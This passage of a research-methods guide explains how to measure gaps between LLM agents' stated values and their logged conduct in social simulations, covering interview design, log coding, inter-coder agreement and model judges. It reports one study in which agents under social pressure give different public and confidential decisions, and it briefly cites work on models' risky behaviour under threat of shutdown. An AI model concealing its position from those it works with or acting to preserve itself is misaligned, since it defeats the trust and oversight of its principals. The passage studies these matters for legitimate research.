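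Asking an agent to recount its past conduct allows the most exact comparison with the log, but it mainly tests memory and candour. If John says he helped everyone and the log contains three refusals, the software may not have stored or retrieved them. These questions are most useful for explaining a gap found in other ways. If John recounts all three refusals accurately and still ranks his neighbours above his business, a missing memory can't explain the gap between his stated values and his conduct. It is also uncertain whether a model can report accurately on its own dispositions. The account should come from a separate copy of the agent, since an agent that has just listed its refusals may rate its own kindness lower.

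### The answer format

Many tests of language models don't allow them to answer that two things matter equally or that it depends, as people often do. Mahajan and colleagues found that this restriction has a large effect on the measured gap. They tested 24 models on sixteen values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. The models compared the values in pairs, which produced a ranking of their stated values, and picked between two actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas, which produced a ranking of the values shown in their choices. Mahajan and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

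They did this with three combinations of answer formats:

| Comparing values | Choosing in dilemmas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick one | Must pick one | Correlations vary widely between models |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must pick one | Much higher correlations for most models |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Correlations near zero or negative for many models |

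For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between stated values and choices in the dilemmas was about 0.2 when the model had to rank two values and about 0.7 when it could decline. The model and its choices were the same in both cases, so a researcher could have reported either a large gap or a fairly small one.

The correlation is higher because the rankings leave out every neutral answer. When a model has no clear preference between, say, privacy and justice, forcing it to choose produces a nearly random answer that adds noise to the ranking. Without these answers, the ranking rests on comparisons where the model has a firmer position, and these predict its choices better. But the higher correlation then covers fewer comparisons, since models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 per cent of the questions about values.

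The correlation in the last row falls to near zero for a similar reason. Some models, such as the 8B versions of Mistral 3, gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas, which left too few choices for a stable ranking. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that these models act against their stated values.

The format also affected whether more capable models looked more consistent. Among the sixteen models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, capability and consistency had a slightly negative, non-significant correlation with forced answers (−0.2). The correlation was positive when the models could be neutral about values (0.58). This second result is suggestive at best, because it comes from only sixteen models and a different correlation measure gave a weaker, non-significant 0.42.

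John's situation resembles the middle row. When a neighbour wants her medicine, even ignoring her is a choice, but in the interview he could reasonably say that it depends. The researcher should allow that answer, report how often he gives it, and ask what it depends on. If he says it depends on how busy the shop is, the researcher can check that prediction against the log. It also helps to calculate the gap once with the neutral answers left out and once with forced answers, because a gap that appears in only one version may come from the question format.

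### Who seems to be listening

John might tell a researcher that he is tired of running errands for his neighbours, but tell the neighbours that it's no trouble. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of difference by having an agent state its position twice at the same moment, once for another agent to read and once off the record.

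Two agents played by the same model discussed a yes-or-no decision for five rounds. In one scenario, they were coauthors deciding whether to submit a manuscript before finishing all the experiments. In another, they sat on a committee considering a promotion, and in the third, they belonged to a coalition deciding whether to endorse a climate bill with weak enforcement. One agent was always junior to the other or dependent on it, and their roles inclined them towards opposite answers. Neither had instructions to win, agree or please.

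On each turn, the model produced a confidential survey and statement for the agent, then a public survey and statement. Each statement began with a decision. Only the public statement entered the shared history. The confidential answers therefore worked like a forked interview, because the model gave them from the agent's current situation and neither agent saw them afterward.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues then varied the relationship between the junior and senior agents. In the baseline, the agents had only their roles. Two conditions gave the junior agent a reason to side with the senior one. On the promotion committee, for example, the senior leader had once secured the junior manager's own promotion, or would soon take part in discussions about the manager's next one. Two more conditions added background that supported the junior agent's own view, such as a history of sponsored candidates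 who had struggled after promotion. They ran each of ten models five times in every combination of three scenarios and five conditions, for a total of 750 runs.

In the baseline, the junior agent's public and confidential decisions differed in 2.8 per cent of turns, compared with 39.9 per cent under pressure to agree. With background that supported its own view, they differed in 0.5 per cent, so neither the promise of confidentiality nor the extra text was enough to produce the large gap. When the junior agent was under pressure, the senior agent, which was not, gave different public and confidential answers in 0.6 per cent of turns.

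The average conceals very large differences between models. These are the percentages of turns in which the junior agent's two decisions differed under pressure:

| Model | Past favour or support | Future stake |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| Grok 4 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| GLM-5 | 82.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 37.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.7 | 0.0 |
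| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.3 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

Pressure can change an agent's answers even when its public and confidential decisions rarely differ. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a future stake, its two decisions never differed, but it sided with the senior agent a third of the time, up from about a tenth in the baseline. The figures also don't show the direction of the difference. With a future stake, DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with the senior agent in 26.7 per cent of confidential answers and only 10.7 per cent of public ones, which is the opposite of hiding dissent behind public agreement.

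The timing of the question also mattered, and a single interview after the first turn would have missed much of the pattern. In the baseline, the difference between public and confidential answers stayed near zero for most models across all five turns, so conversation alone didn't make the answers diverge. Under pressure, the differences in the climate scenario were already high on the first turn and rose steadily. In the manuscript scenario, they were modest at first and peaked in the middle turns at the highest level of any scenario. They were smallest in the promotion scenario. Once their answers diverged, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 usually continued to give different answers, while several other models went back and forth. In one run, GPT-OSS-120B twice reversed its public and confidential decisions together before they diverged on the last turn.

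The surveys show roughly how noisy such measurements are. Even in the baseline, 35.8 per cent of paired ratings on a five-point scale differed between the public and confidential versions, compared with 53.9 per cent under pressure. Pairs with ratings on opposite sides of neutral were much rarer, at 2.6 per cent in the baseline and 6.6 per cent under pressure. A one-point difference between two of John's ratings is therefore weak evidence of anything, but a change from agreement to disagreement deserves attention.

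In one promotion run, the junior manager switched to publicly supporting the candidate on the second turn but opposed the promotion off the record throughout. At the end, it said confidentially that it had sided with the committee partly to honour its sponsor's influence. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the confidential response as a second output under a different framing, with no privileged access to belief, and warn against reading it as what the agent really thinks.

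One reason for caution is that an off-the-record prompt may simply lead the model to repeat its role description. The manager's description already states that, on the evidence alone, the manager would be inclined to delay the promotion, and the policy director's description in the climate scenario has a similar line. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the junior coauthor's description in the manuscript scenario has no such line, and that scenario produced the largest differences.

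The public statements in this experiment are also actions, since the other agent reads them and responds. The 39.9 per cent difference is therefore a kind of gap between interview and conduct, and it appeared when the agent had a reason to please someone who could see only one of its answers. If John's interview is confidential and the whole town can see his conduct, part of his gap may have the same cause. The researcher can estimate how much by telling some copies of John that nobody in the town will see their answers and others that the neighbours will read them. If the answers meant for the neighbours match the log and the confidential ones don't, the audience probably accounts for much of the gap.

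In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) built different audiences into a larger simulation. Ten agents talked for sixteen turns under rising social pressure, and each could speak publicly, whisper to chosen agents or write a monologue that only the researcher saw. With Llama 3.3 70B in Japanese, a short list of ethical rules increased a measure of divergence between private and public output. The measure combines use of the monologue with how protective or sexual the agents' language is. It doesn't compare two answers to the same question, so it can't replace a matched pair of interviews. GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't reproduce the full Llama pattern, so this kind of difference again depended heavily on the model.

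### When every agent gives the top answer

An interview can also fail because every agent gives the best possible answer. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an agent behaves the same after its operator replaces the underlying model. The agents were office assistants with three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners and a persona that called rules non-negotiable. The models were GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

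In each of 5,760 runs, the agent first answered a question about how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose an option in a workplace scenario and had to decide again after someone challenged its choice. A separate model rated the first answer from 1 (no commitment to the rules) to 5 (absolute commitment). Kang and colleagues counted a "say-do gap" whenever the rating was at least 4 and the final choice broke the rules.

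Every run got at least a 4. With the full persona and memories, the results were:

| Model | Average commitment | Followed the rules | Say-do gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.98 | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 94.5% | 5.5% |

The last two columns add up to 100 per cent in every row, so the gap is just the share of runs in which the agent broke the rules. The researchers point out that they would have got the same figures without the interview. The interview also did not reveal a real difference in conduct. The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points, but Gemma's agents professed strong commitment with or without them.

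Kang and colleagues suggest that a question about the specific policy might separate the agents better, but they didn't test one. They also didn't fork the interview, so the model's declaration of commitment was still in the conversation when it made its choice. Nobody can tell whether the declaration made violations rarer, because there were no runs without the question.

The question probably failed because the agent could give a strong answer without giving anything up. Asking John whether he values helping people has the same weakness. A better question makes him consider a trade-off, such as whether he would rather be there for his neighbours or have a successful business, how late he would keep the shop open for someone, or how many of ten such requests he would accept in a busy week. A choice between two values shows only which one he ranks higher, so the researcher also needs some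 questions that ask for amounts.

A researcher can run a pilot to find useless questions before the simulation starts. The researcher writes one generous and one indifferent version of John's persona and interviews both. If both versions give the same top answer to a question, that question can't register a change in John's benevolence during the run, and the researcher should replace it.

### A short interview protocol

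1. Pilot the questions on contrasting personas, and replace any that nearly every agent answers in the same way.
2. At each wave, save the agent's complete state and interview only copies. Ask for predictions before the stretch of log that they concern, and for accounts of past conduct after it.
3. Put one question to each copy. Use the persona, summary and retrieval method that the software uses for actions, and save the exact prompt along with the answer.
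4. Tell the agent who is asking and who will see the answer, in the same words at every wave. Interview a second set of copies with a different audience.
5. Ask each question about ten times, with a new copy each time, and vary the order of any options.
6. Accept "equal" and "depends" as answers, record how often they occur, and then ask another set of copies to choose.
7. Repeat some of the runs with interviews that the agents remember, and compare the enacted values with those from the forked runs.

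## Coding the action log

The log entry "John Lin closes the pharmacy and goes home" could describe an ordinary evening, or one on which he left a sick neighbour without her medicine. Whether the action is evidence about his benevolence depends on the situation. To measure enacted benevolence from a log, a researcher has to find the moments when the agent could have been kind and work out how often it was. The researcher can't do this if the software saved only the actions.

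### What to record for each choice

| Field | What to save | Example for John Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Game time, and the order of events within a time step | Day 2, 17:58 |
| Situation | The exact prompt, including retrieved memories, and who was present | A neighbour asks him to bring her medicine across town |
| Options | The menu, or the commands the software would have accepted | Go now, offer tomorrow, refuse, ignore her |
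| Stated reason | Any reasoning the model wrote, in a separate file | He still has to count the till |
| Action | The action the model proposed and the one the software carried out | He refuses |
| Outcome | What changed in the town | She goes home without the medicine |

The researcher needs the exact prompt because a description of how the software builds prompts usually leaves something out. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a checklist for reporting this kind of simulation, scored published simulations from 0 to 2 on how well they describe each point where they call a model. Only 2 of 22 calls got full marks for explaining the order and placement of material in the prompt, and 11 of 27 for explaining what the software cuts when the prompt is too long. If the software cut the neighbour's request, the model playing John never received it, so he didn't ignore her.

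Proposed and executed actions need separate entries because some simulators edit what agents decide. The simulator in *AIvilization v0* (2026) inserts meals, sleep and hospital visits, changes the quantities in trades, and deletes commands that are empty, are too long or contain an unknown verb. If the log recorded only executed actions, the software's choices would look like the agent's, and an agent whose command was deleted would appear to have done nothing.

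*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) has a log worth copying. In its simulated social network, one or two agents try to persuade between 16 and 41 others of a policy, such as a carbon tax, over ten rounds. The software records five types of event:

- An exposure event records each post that reached an agent, who wrote it, and whether it arrived because the agent follows the author or because the feed algorithm added it.
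- A rationale event records the agent's thoughts and the actions it proposes.
- An action event records what the agent then did, in a second call to the model. There are nine possible actions, including posting, liking, reposting and an explicit choice to do nothing.
- A belief check records how strongly the agent agrees with the policy, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- A summary event closes each round with the totals.

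A researcher can use the exposure events to reconstruct what each agent had been shown when it acted. Because doing nothing is an explicit choice, the researcher can also distinguish an agent that declined to act from one whose output is missing.

The study records both agents' beliefs and their actions, as measuring a value-action gap requires, but it doesn't calculate one. It compares the belief checks with what agents had read and with what they wrote. With a single persuader, 53.4 per cent of the GPT-4o agents moved towards the policy and ended up in favour of it. Yet across the study's messages, only 0.18 per cent announced a reversal of opinion and 12.4 per cent a softening. The study also compares the persuaders' plans with their messages. For example, 84.8 per cent of plans appealed to what other people think, but only 49.6 per cent of messages did. The log would also allow each agent's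 likes and reposts to be scored as for or against the policy and compared with the agent's belief, but the study doesn't do this.

### Opportunities as the denominator

Suppose John gave away medicine ten times in a week. If twelve neighbours asked him for it, he is a generous man. If a hundred asked, he turned away nine in ten. The count is the same in both cases, so the enacted value has to be a rate:

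enacted value = opportunities the agent took / all the opportunities it had

This gives 0.83 for the first week and 0.10 for the second. The first figure is much less certain because it is based on only twelve choices, compared with a hundred requests for the second. If the choices were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 0.55 to 0.95 for the first week and 0.06 to 0.17 for the second. Choices within one run influence each other through the agent's memory, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

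Some simulations limit which actions an agent can choose. In the simulated technology forum in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), an agent chooses on each turn between doing nothing and two actions that the software draws at random from five. Commenting has a weight of 6 per cent in the draw, so an agent may comment rarely because it rarely has the option. A researcher who counted comments to measure sociability would partly be measuring the random draw.

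Studies often count behaviours in the log. *Human Values Matter* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5 to count seven behaviours, including cooperation, deception and power-seeking, in each three-day window of a simulated community's log. The counts change as more residents hold a given value. But when more residents are cooperative, they may also make more offers of cooperation, so the cooperation count can rise even if no resident accepts a larger share of offers.

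Refusals are easiest to count when agents must respond to every item. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents mark each post they view with a like, a dislike or "not interact", so the log records each refusal. In *Belief Cascades*, a single decision to do nothing can cover a feed of ten posts, so a researcher would have to use the exposure events to recover the ten chances to reply.

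Many opportunities to help in a simulated town arise without a request. For example, if a neighbour drops her shopping outside the pharmacy and John's prompt mentions it, he has a chance to help. Coders should mark such opportunities before they see what he did. Otherwise they are more likely to notice the dropped shopping when he picks it up than when he walks past, which inflates the measured rate of helping.

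A rate also doesn't show how many opportunities an agent had or how hard they were. An agent that avoids its neighbours may get only two requests and grant both. Another may be known for its kindness, so it gets increasingly demanding requests and eventually refuses some. The researcher should therefore report the number of opportunities with every rate, and give separate rates for easy and demanding requests. If the mix of requests changes between waves, the researcher should also adjust the rates before comparing them.

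### A small codebook for benevolence

A codebook is a set of written rules that tells coders how to classify each situation. This one would do for John:

| Rule | Instruction to the coder |
|---|---|
| Unit | Treat each need as one case, from the moment it appears in the agent's prompt until the agent acts or the chance passes. Repeated requests for the same thing are one case. |
| Inclusion | Count the case as an opportunity if a relative, friend, neighbour or colleague needs something and the agent could help at some cost in time, money or goods. Code "helped" or "did not help". |
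| Exclusion | Leave out needs of strangers, which belong to universalism, and ordinary sales at the normal price. |
| Ambiguous case | If the person in need has a vote that the agent wants, code "mixed motive", whether or not the agent helps. |
| Failed action | Code "helped" if the agent tried and the attempt could have worked, given what its prompt contained. Record the failure under outcome. |
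| Impossible action | If no available action could have helped, there was no opportunity. If the agent gave a command that the software could not carry out, code "invalid". |

Suppose John is standing for the town council and gives a neighbour free medicine on the day before the election. The gift helps her, but it is ambiguous because it could express power as easily as benevolence. The rule therefore puts every request from a voter in a separate category, whatever John does about it. This category will show if he is generous to voters but refuses similar requests from people without a vote. Leaving out only the gifts that look like bribes would bias the score, because his refusals to voters would still count against him while his gifts to them would not be counted.

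A promise such as "I'll bring it tonight" doesn't count as help yet. Under the unit rule, the coder keeps the case open until the evening and then records whether the agent came.

Suppose a two-day log contains seventeen needs. Four are ordinary sales, two come from voters, and one ends in a command that the software couldn't read. Excluding these leaves ten opportunities. John helped in four of them, so his enacted benevolence is 0.4. If he also gave both voters what they wanted, counting those gifts as kindness would raise the score to 0.5. It makes sense to report both figures, since the same behavior can get either score depending on how the codebook treats gifts to voters.

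Likes in *Belief Cascades* are as weak a signal as agreement was in Smallville. With a single persuader active, likes made up 76 to 80 per cent of the GPT-4.1 agents' actions, whether or not the agents had seen the persuader's own posts. The researcher should test the codebook on a pilot run to find uninformative actions like these, revise it at that stage, and then keep it unchanged for the main runs.

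### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

However careful the rules are, people will apply them differently. In blind double coding, two people code the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they code a hundred opportunities:

| | Coder B: helped | Coder B: did not help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: helped | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Coder A: did not help | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

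They agree in 80 cases, but they would agree in some cases even if they coded at random. Coder A says "helped" 40 per cent of the time and Coder B 50 per cent, so by chance they would both say it in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of cases. They would both say "did not help" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how far they exceed this chance agreement of 50 per cent:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

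A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Conventions differ, but many researchers accept about 0.8 and treat a kappa much below 0.6 as a reason to rewrite the coding rules. The coders here agree in four cases out of five, but they would give the same agent enacted values of 0.4 and 0.5, so their disagreement changes the measured gap.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one code is rare. If each coder finds help in six of a hundred cases, but only two of those cases are the same, they still agree in 92 cases. Chance agreement is about 89 per cent, which gives a kappa of only 0.29. A reader given only the 92 per cent figure would not see that the coders can't reliably identify help.

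Researchers should calculate kappa from the original codes, before the coders discuss their disagreements. Separate kappas for whether there was an opportunity and whether the agent took it are helpful, because coders disagree about the two for different reasons. If they can't agree on whether dropped shopping counts as a need, for example, a clearer definition of "helped" won't resolve the disagreement.

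### What the coders should not see

Coders should work without seeing the interview answers. If they have read that John always makes time for his neighbours, they may give him the benefit of the doubt when he sends someone away with a vague promise. They would then code his actions as closer to his stated value than they were, and the measured gap would be too small.

Coders must not see the agent's stated reasons either. When John writes that he is closing early "so that everyone gets home safely", he is describing himself, much as he does in an interview. If a coder accepts that description, the score for his enacted value will partly reflect his stated value. Seeing the agent's persona has the same effect. Coders also shouldn't know which wave a case comes from, in case they expect the agents to get worse over time.

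Hiding the stated reasons from coders may discard real evidence, because benevolence is a motive and a stated reason can reveal it. A researcher can recover some of that evidence by locking the first set of codes, then having other coders repeat the work with the reasons visible. If the second group credits John with more kindness, the difference shows either how much his explanations overstate his kindness or how much of it the first group missed. In either case, the researcher should take the enacted value from the blind codes.

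The record of what an agent says and the record of what it does can also influence each other. In *Belief Cascades*, the prompt for each belief check lists the agent's recent actions, and the persona given to the model before each action describes the agent's stance based on its current belief score. This design is reasonable for a study of persuasion, but a gap calculated from these two records would probably be too small.

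### Reading a decision from an agent's prose

Researchers sometimes also code an agent's reasoning, to check whether the agent does what it has just decided to do. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found that this comparison can show a large gap where none exists. Language models playing Texas Hold'em poker explained their thinking and then output a command such as "call" or "raise". Wang extracted the stated decision in two ways. One program searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one it found. The other read a labelled line on which the agent had to write its decision as a single word.

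| Model | Contradictions, decision read from prose | Contradictions, decision read from label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few readable answers | 1.4% |

The first program misread some answers because people and models mention options that they don't choose. Suppose an agent writes that it should raise, adds that calling would be best against a more cautious opponent, and then raises. The program takes "call" as the decision and records a contradiction. It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's answers and a quarter of Flash-Lite's.

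Flash-Lite gives the cleaner comparison because its two percentages seem to come from the same run. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, Haiku's come from different sets of decisions, about 200 for the prose and 1,900 for the label. Flash-Lite's fall from 22.0 to 1.8 per cent is large enough to support the point without Haiku's figures.

Most of the real inconsistency arose earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. In a further test, the agent had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot it would have to pay to stay in, a rule for comparing the two, and its decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the share at 0.167. Its rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the share by more than 0.05, which it did. Haiku instead decided to call, because the hand had only "marginal strength", and its action matched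 that decision.

Haiku departed from a reference strategy in 731 of 1,928 readable decisions, and Wang could classify 653 of these errors. About 38 per cent of the classified errors came from a poor estimate of the chance of winning, 33 per cent came from misapplying the stated rule, and 29 per cent were close calls. Haiku was too cautious in all but one of the 218 misapplications. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule less often, in 3.1 per cent of its decisions compared with 11.3 per cent for Haiku.

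A simulated agent, John, might write that his neighbour's illness matters more than the till, decide to stay and count the till, and stay. Comparing only his decision with his action would miss that both conflict with his reasoning. The log should therefore record the reasoning, decision and action in separate fields, with the decision chosen from a fixed list. Wang notes that such labels may change how an agent behaves, so it would be wise to run some agents without them.

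The poker agents stated a decision and carried it out in the same reply, so the low figures in the table aren't evidence that an interview a day earlier would predict what they do.

### Using a language model as the coder

A long run can contain far more choices than two people can read, so researchers often have a language model apply the codebook and usually check its labels on a small sample. *Survive at All Costs* (2026), which examines risky behaviour by models under threat, used one language model to judge the models' reasoning and another to judge their behaviour. Three of the researchers labelled 50 samples for each judge, half positive and half negative. The judges matched the majority label 88 and 90 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is 50 per cent with this even split, which gives kappas of 0.76 and 0.80.

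That result is respectable, but a balanced sample can overstate how reliable a coder's labels will be on an unbalanced log. Suppose a model correctly codes 90 per cent of kind acts and 90 per cent of other acts, and only 5 in 100 choices are kind. In every 100 choices, it will on average code 4.5 kind acts and 9.5 other acts as kind, so about two thirds of the acts it reports as kind will be errors.

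People who check a model's codes should code the same entries themselves before they see the model's. In *Belief Cascades*, two annotators judged whether a model had correctly identified persuasion techniques in 50 messages, and they accepted 87.3 per cent of its labels. They didn't know which model had written each message, but they saw the labels they were judging. The figure may be somewhat high, because accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at it independently.

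Even fairly accurate codes can lead to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 social science annotation tasks with many combinations of models and settings, and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusions were wrong in 31 to 50 per cent of cases, even with highly capable models. Small changes in the setup could make a correct conclusion wrong, so a researcher who tries several coding prompts could unintentionally pick the one that produces an interesting gap. Researchers should fix the prompt and the model before calculating any results.

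Comparing the codes one model assigns with another model's description of itself carries a more specific risk. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 25 models rated themselves on statements about their own habits, such as giving more context than the user asked for. The answers formed five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models then wrote 2,500 replies to everyday requests. Three language models judged all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

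Self-reports barely correlated with human ratings, averaging .09 across the five scales, with a confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Verbosity was a partial exception at .40, but its interval also included zero. The human ratings were noisy but still contained some information, since their correlation with the model judges' ratings averaged .51.

On responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, self-reports correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. A researcher using only the model judges would have concluded that the models described themselves fairly accurately. The evidence for this difference is modest. It comes from 25 models and a single test (p = .042), with no correction for testing five scales, and the study calls the pattern suggestive.

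The link remained after the analysis controlled for the length, formatting and exclamation marks of the replies. If the pattern is real, the judges and the self-descriptions may share a trained idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model that coded John's log might then label as kind the same actions that another model, playing John, would label as kind, and report a smaller gap than people would. Choosing a coder from a different company may not prevent this, since the pattern appeared even though no judge in the study rated models from its own provider. Comparing several judges wouldn't reveal the problem either if they all agreed.

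Length did affect the judges' ratings of verbosity, which correlated at .87 with the number of words in the replies, compared with .44 for people's ratings. A model coder might therefore rate a long, warm refusal more favorably than a curt "Here you are". One precaution is to give the coder a plain record of who needed what, what John could have done and what he did, leaving out what he said. Where his words matter, as in a promise, the record can include just that sentence.

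Judging whether John delivered the medicine should be easier than judging responsiveness. The judges in the study agreed closely on guardedness, with an average correlation of .83, but poorly on deference, with an average of .32. Coding visible events should bring agreement closer to .83, though this needs testing on each simulation's own log.

To test the model's coding, a researcher can have two people blind-code a random sample of cases from every wave. Suppose the people find that agents helped in 80 of 200 opportunities, and the model counts 110. The enacted value is then 0.40 by the people's coding and 0.55 by the model's, so with a stated value of 0.9, the gap is 0.50 or 0.35. The researcher should then correct the model's scores, or rewrite its instructions and test them on a new sample. The researcher must also compare the coding separately for each wave, because if the model counts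 more actions as help as the agents' language changes, the gap would appear to shrink during the run.

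## Matching the two records and computing the gap

Suppose Mara, an agent who grows vegetables in a simulated village, says in an interview that her neighbours matter a great deal to her, but later refuses one of them food. Her answer covers everything she might do for anyone she knows, while the refusal is a single act, perhaps on a day when she had nothing to spare. Before computing a gap, the researcher must check that both records concern the same conduct and use the same unit.

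### Action, target, context and time

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, divided attitudes and behaviours into four elements: an action, the target it is directed at, the context and the time. They found strong relations between attitudes and behaviour only in studies where at least the action and target matched. In Ajzen and colleagues' example of adult education, the action is enrolling, the target is a course, the context is a nearby college and the time is the course's next run. A researcher who doesn't care where people enrol can leave out the college and extend the time to twelve months, but must then change the attitude question in the same way.

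For Mara, the interviewer might ask: "Think of the next ten times a neighbour asks you for food and you can afford to give it. How many times will you give some?" Each part of the question needs its own filter on the log:

| Element | Interview question | Log entries to count |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Giving food | Gifts of food, but not sales or promises she didn't keep |
| Target | Neighbours who ask | Requests from villagers, but not from passing travellers |
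| Context | When she can afford it | Requests made when she had more food than she needed that day |
| Time | The next ten requests | Requests made after the interview |

Suppose the log for the days after the interview contains 27 requests for food. Two came from travellers, and five came when Mara had nothing to spare. She gave food in 12 of the other 20 cases, a rate of 0.60. If she had predicted a rate of 0.90, the gap would be 0.30. Counting all 27 requests would lower her rate to 0.44 and raise the gap to 0.46, so about a third of that larger gap would come from including the seven requests that her prediction didn't cover.

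Mara's prediction covers ten requests, but the log has twenty. A strict comparison would use only the first ten, which would make the rate much less certain. If she gave food six times in each set of ten, it seems reasonable to use all twenty.

Research on people suggests how much matching matters. Ajzen and Fishbein's review found a correlation of .83 between how well a study matched its measures and how strongly attitudes predicted behaviour. They were testing their own principle, though, so a later meta-analysis of eight studies that varied only the match is more convincing. Ajzen and colleagues report that in those studies, attitudes towards the specific behaviour correlated with it at .54, and general attitudes at only .13. Timing can matter just as much. In one re-analysis, intentions correlated with behaviour at .60 after a month and .12 after a year. A simulated agent may experience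 a lot in a few game days, so the interview should come just before the stretch of log it concerns.

The context also includes how hard the action is. In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that many contradictions between words and deeds are only apparent, because one is easier than the other. In LaPiere's study, a moderately prejudiced hotelier would find it easier to turn away Chinese guests by letter than in person. Mara could have a gap for the same reason if her interview assumes a good harvest and the log covers a shortage. Difficulty probably doesn't explain every gap. In a 2004 experiment, some people agreed to a hypothetical donation but refused to make a real one, and they viewed donating just as favourably as people who agreed to both.

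Sometimes the two records can't match this closely. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) uses a short survey to measure each agent's preference on a topic and its openness to other views, then scores how far the agents agree in each turn of a conversation. Survey answers can't be compared directly with agreement scores, so the study uses a model of human behaviour to predict agreement from the answers. This method can compare a broad questionnaire with a conversation log, but a poor fit could mean either that the agents are inconsistent or that the model of human behaviour doesn't apply to them.

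### Many acts instead of one

Mara's refusal on the second day is weak evidence even about her willingness to give food, since another sample from the model might have produced a gift. The personality psychologist Seymour Epstein made a similar argument about people. In 1968 Walter Mischel concluded that traits seldom correlate with conduct above .30, and some psychologists took this as evidence that broad traits don't exist. In *Lo que he aprendido tras 40 años de investigación en personalidad*, a Spanish translation of a 1997 essay, Epstein (2002) attributes the low correlations to the measures of conduct, most of which relied on a single act on a single occasion.

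Epstein tested this with people who recorded their most satisfying and most upsetting moments every day for thirty days. He correlated the first day with the second, then the average of days 1 and 3 with the average of days 2 and 4, and continued until he was comparing all the odd days with all the even ones. The correlations rose as he added days, and many ended above .80. He found the same pattern in judges' ratings and in behaviour observed inside and outside the laboratory.

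The increase followed the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliable an average becomes with more observations:

reliability of an average of k acts = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between single acts across agents. If r is .20, an average of five acts has a reliability of .56, and an average of sixteen has a reliability of .80. A simulation that gives each agent three or four chances to help is therefore unlikely to rank the agents reliably.

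Mischel and Philip Peake objected that averaging ignores differences between situations. Epstein replied that a researcher can average over many occasions of one situation or over many situations, depending on the question. Twenty food requests are enough to estimate roughly how Mara responds to food requests, but even two hundred more wouldn't show how benevolent she is in general.

A general value needs to be compared with a range of acts. In a 1974 study described by Ajzen and colleagues, people reported which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. Their general attitudes to religion usually predicted single behaviours poorly but correlated at .61 to .71 with the total number performed.

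When a researcher combines different kinds of act, the result depends on how each kind is weighted. Suppose Mara also sat with a sick neighbour on one of four occasions and lent her tools on two of four. Pooling all 28 opportunities gives an enacted benevolence of 0.54, which mostly reflects the food requests. Averaging the three rates gives 0.45. The average is closer to Schwartz's idea of a goal that applies across situations, but it is less certain because two of the three rates come from only four choices each.

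### Asking for a rate

Many interviews ask for a rating instead of a prediction. Suppose Mara rates the importance of feeding her neighbours at 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts this to 0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by 5 would give 0.90, which is too high because the original scale starts at 1.

Neither number means that Mara promised to give food about 90 per cent of the time. She could rate her winter stores at 4.8, keep her food half the time for that reason, and still mean what she said about her neighbours. Subtracting her rate of giving from her rating would produce a number, but that number could change with the scale or its labels even if Mara stayed the same.

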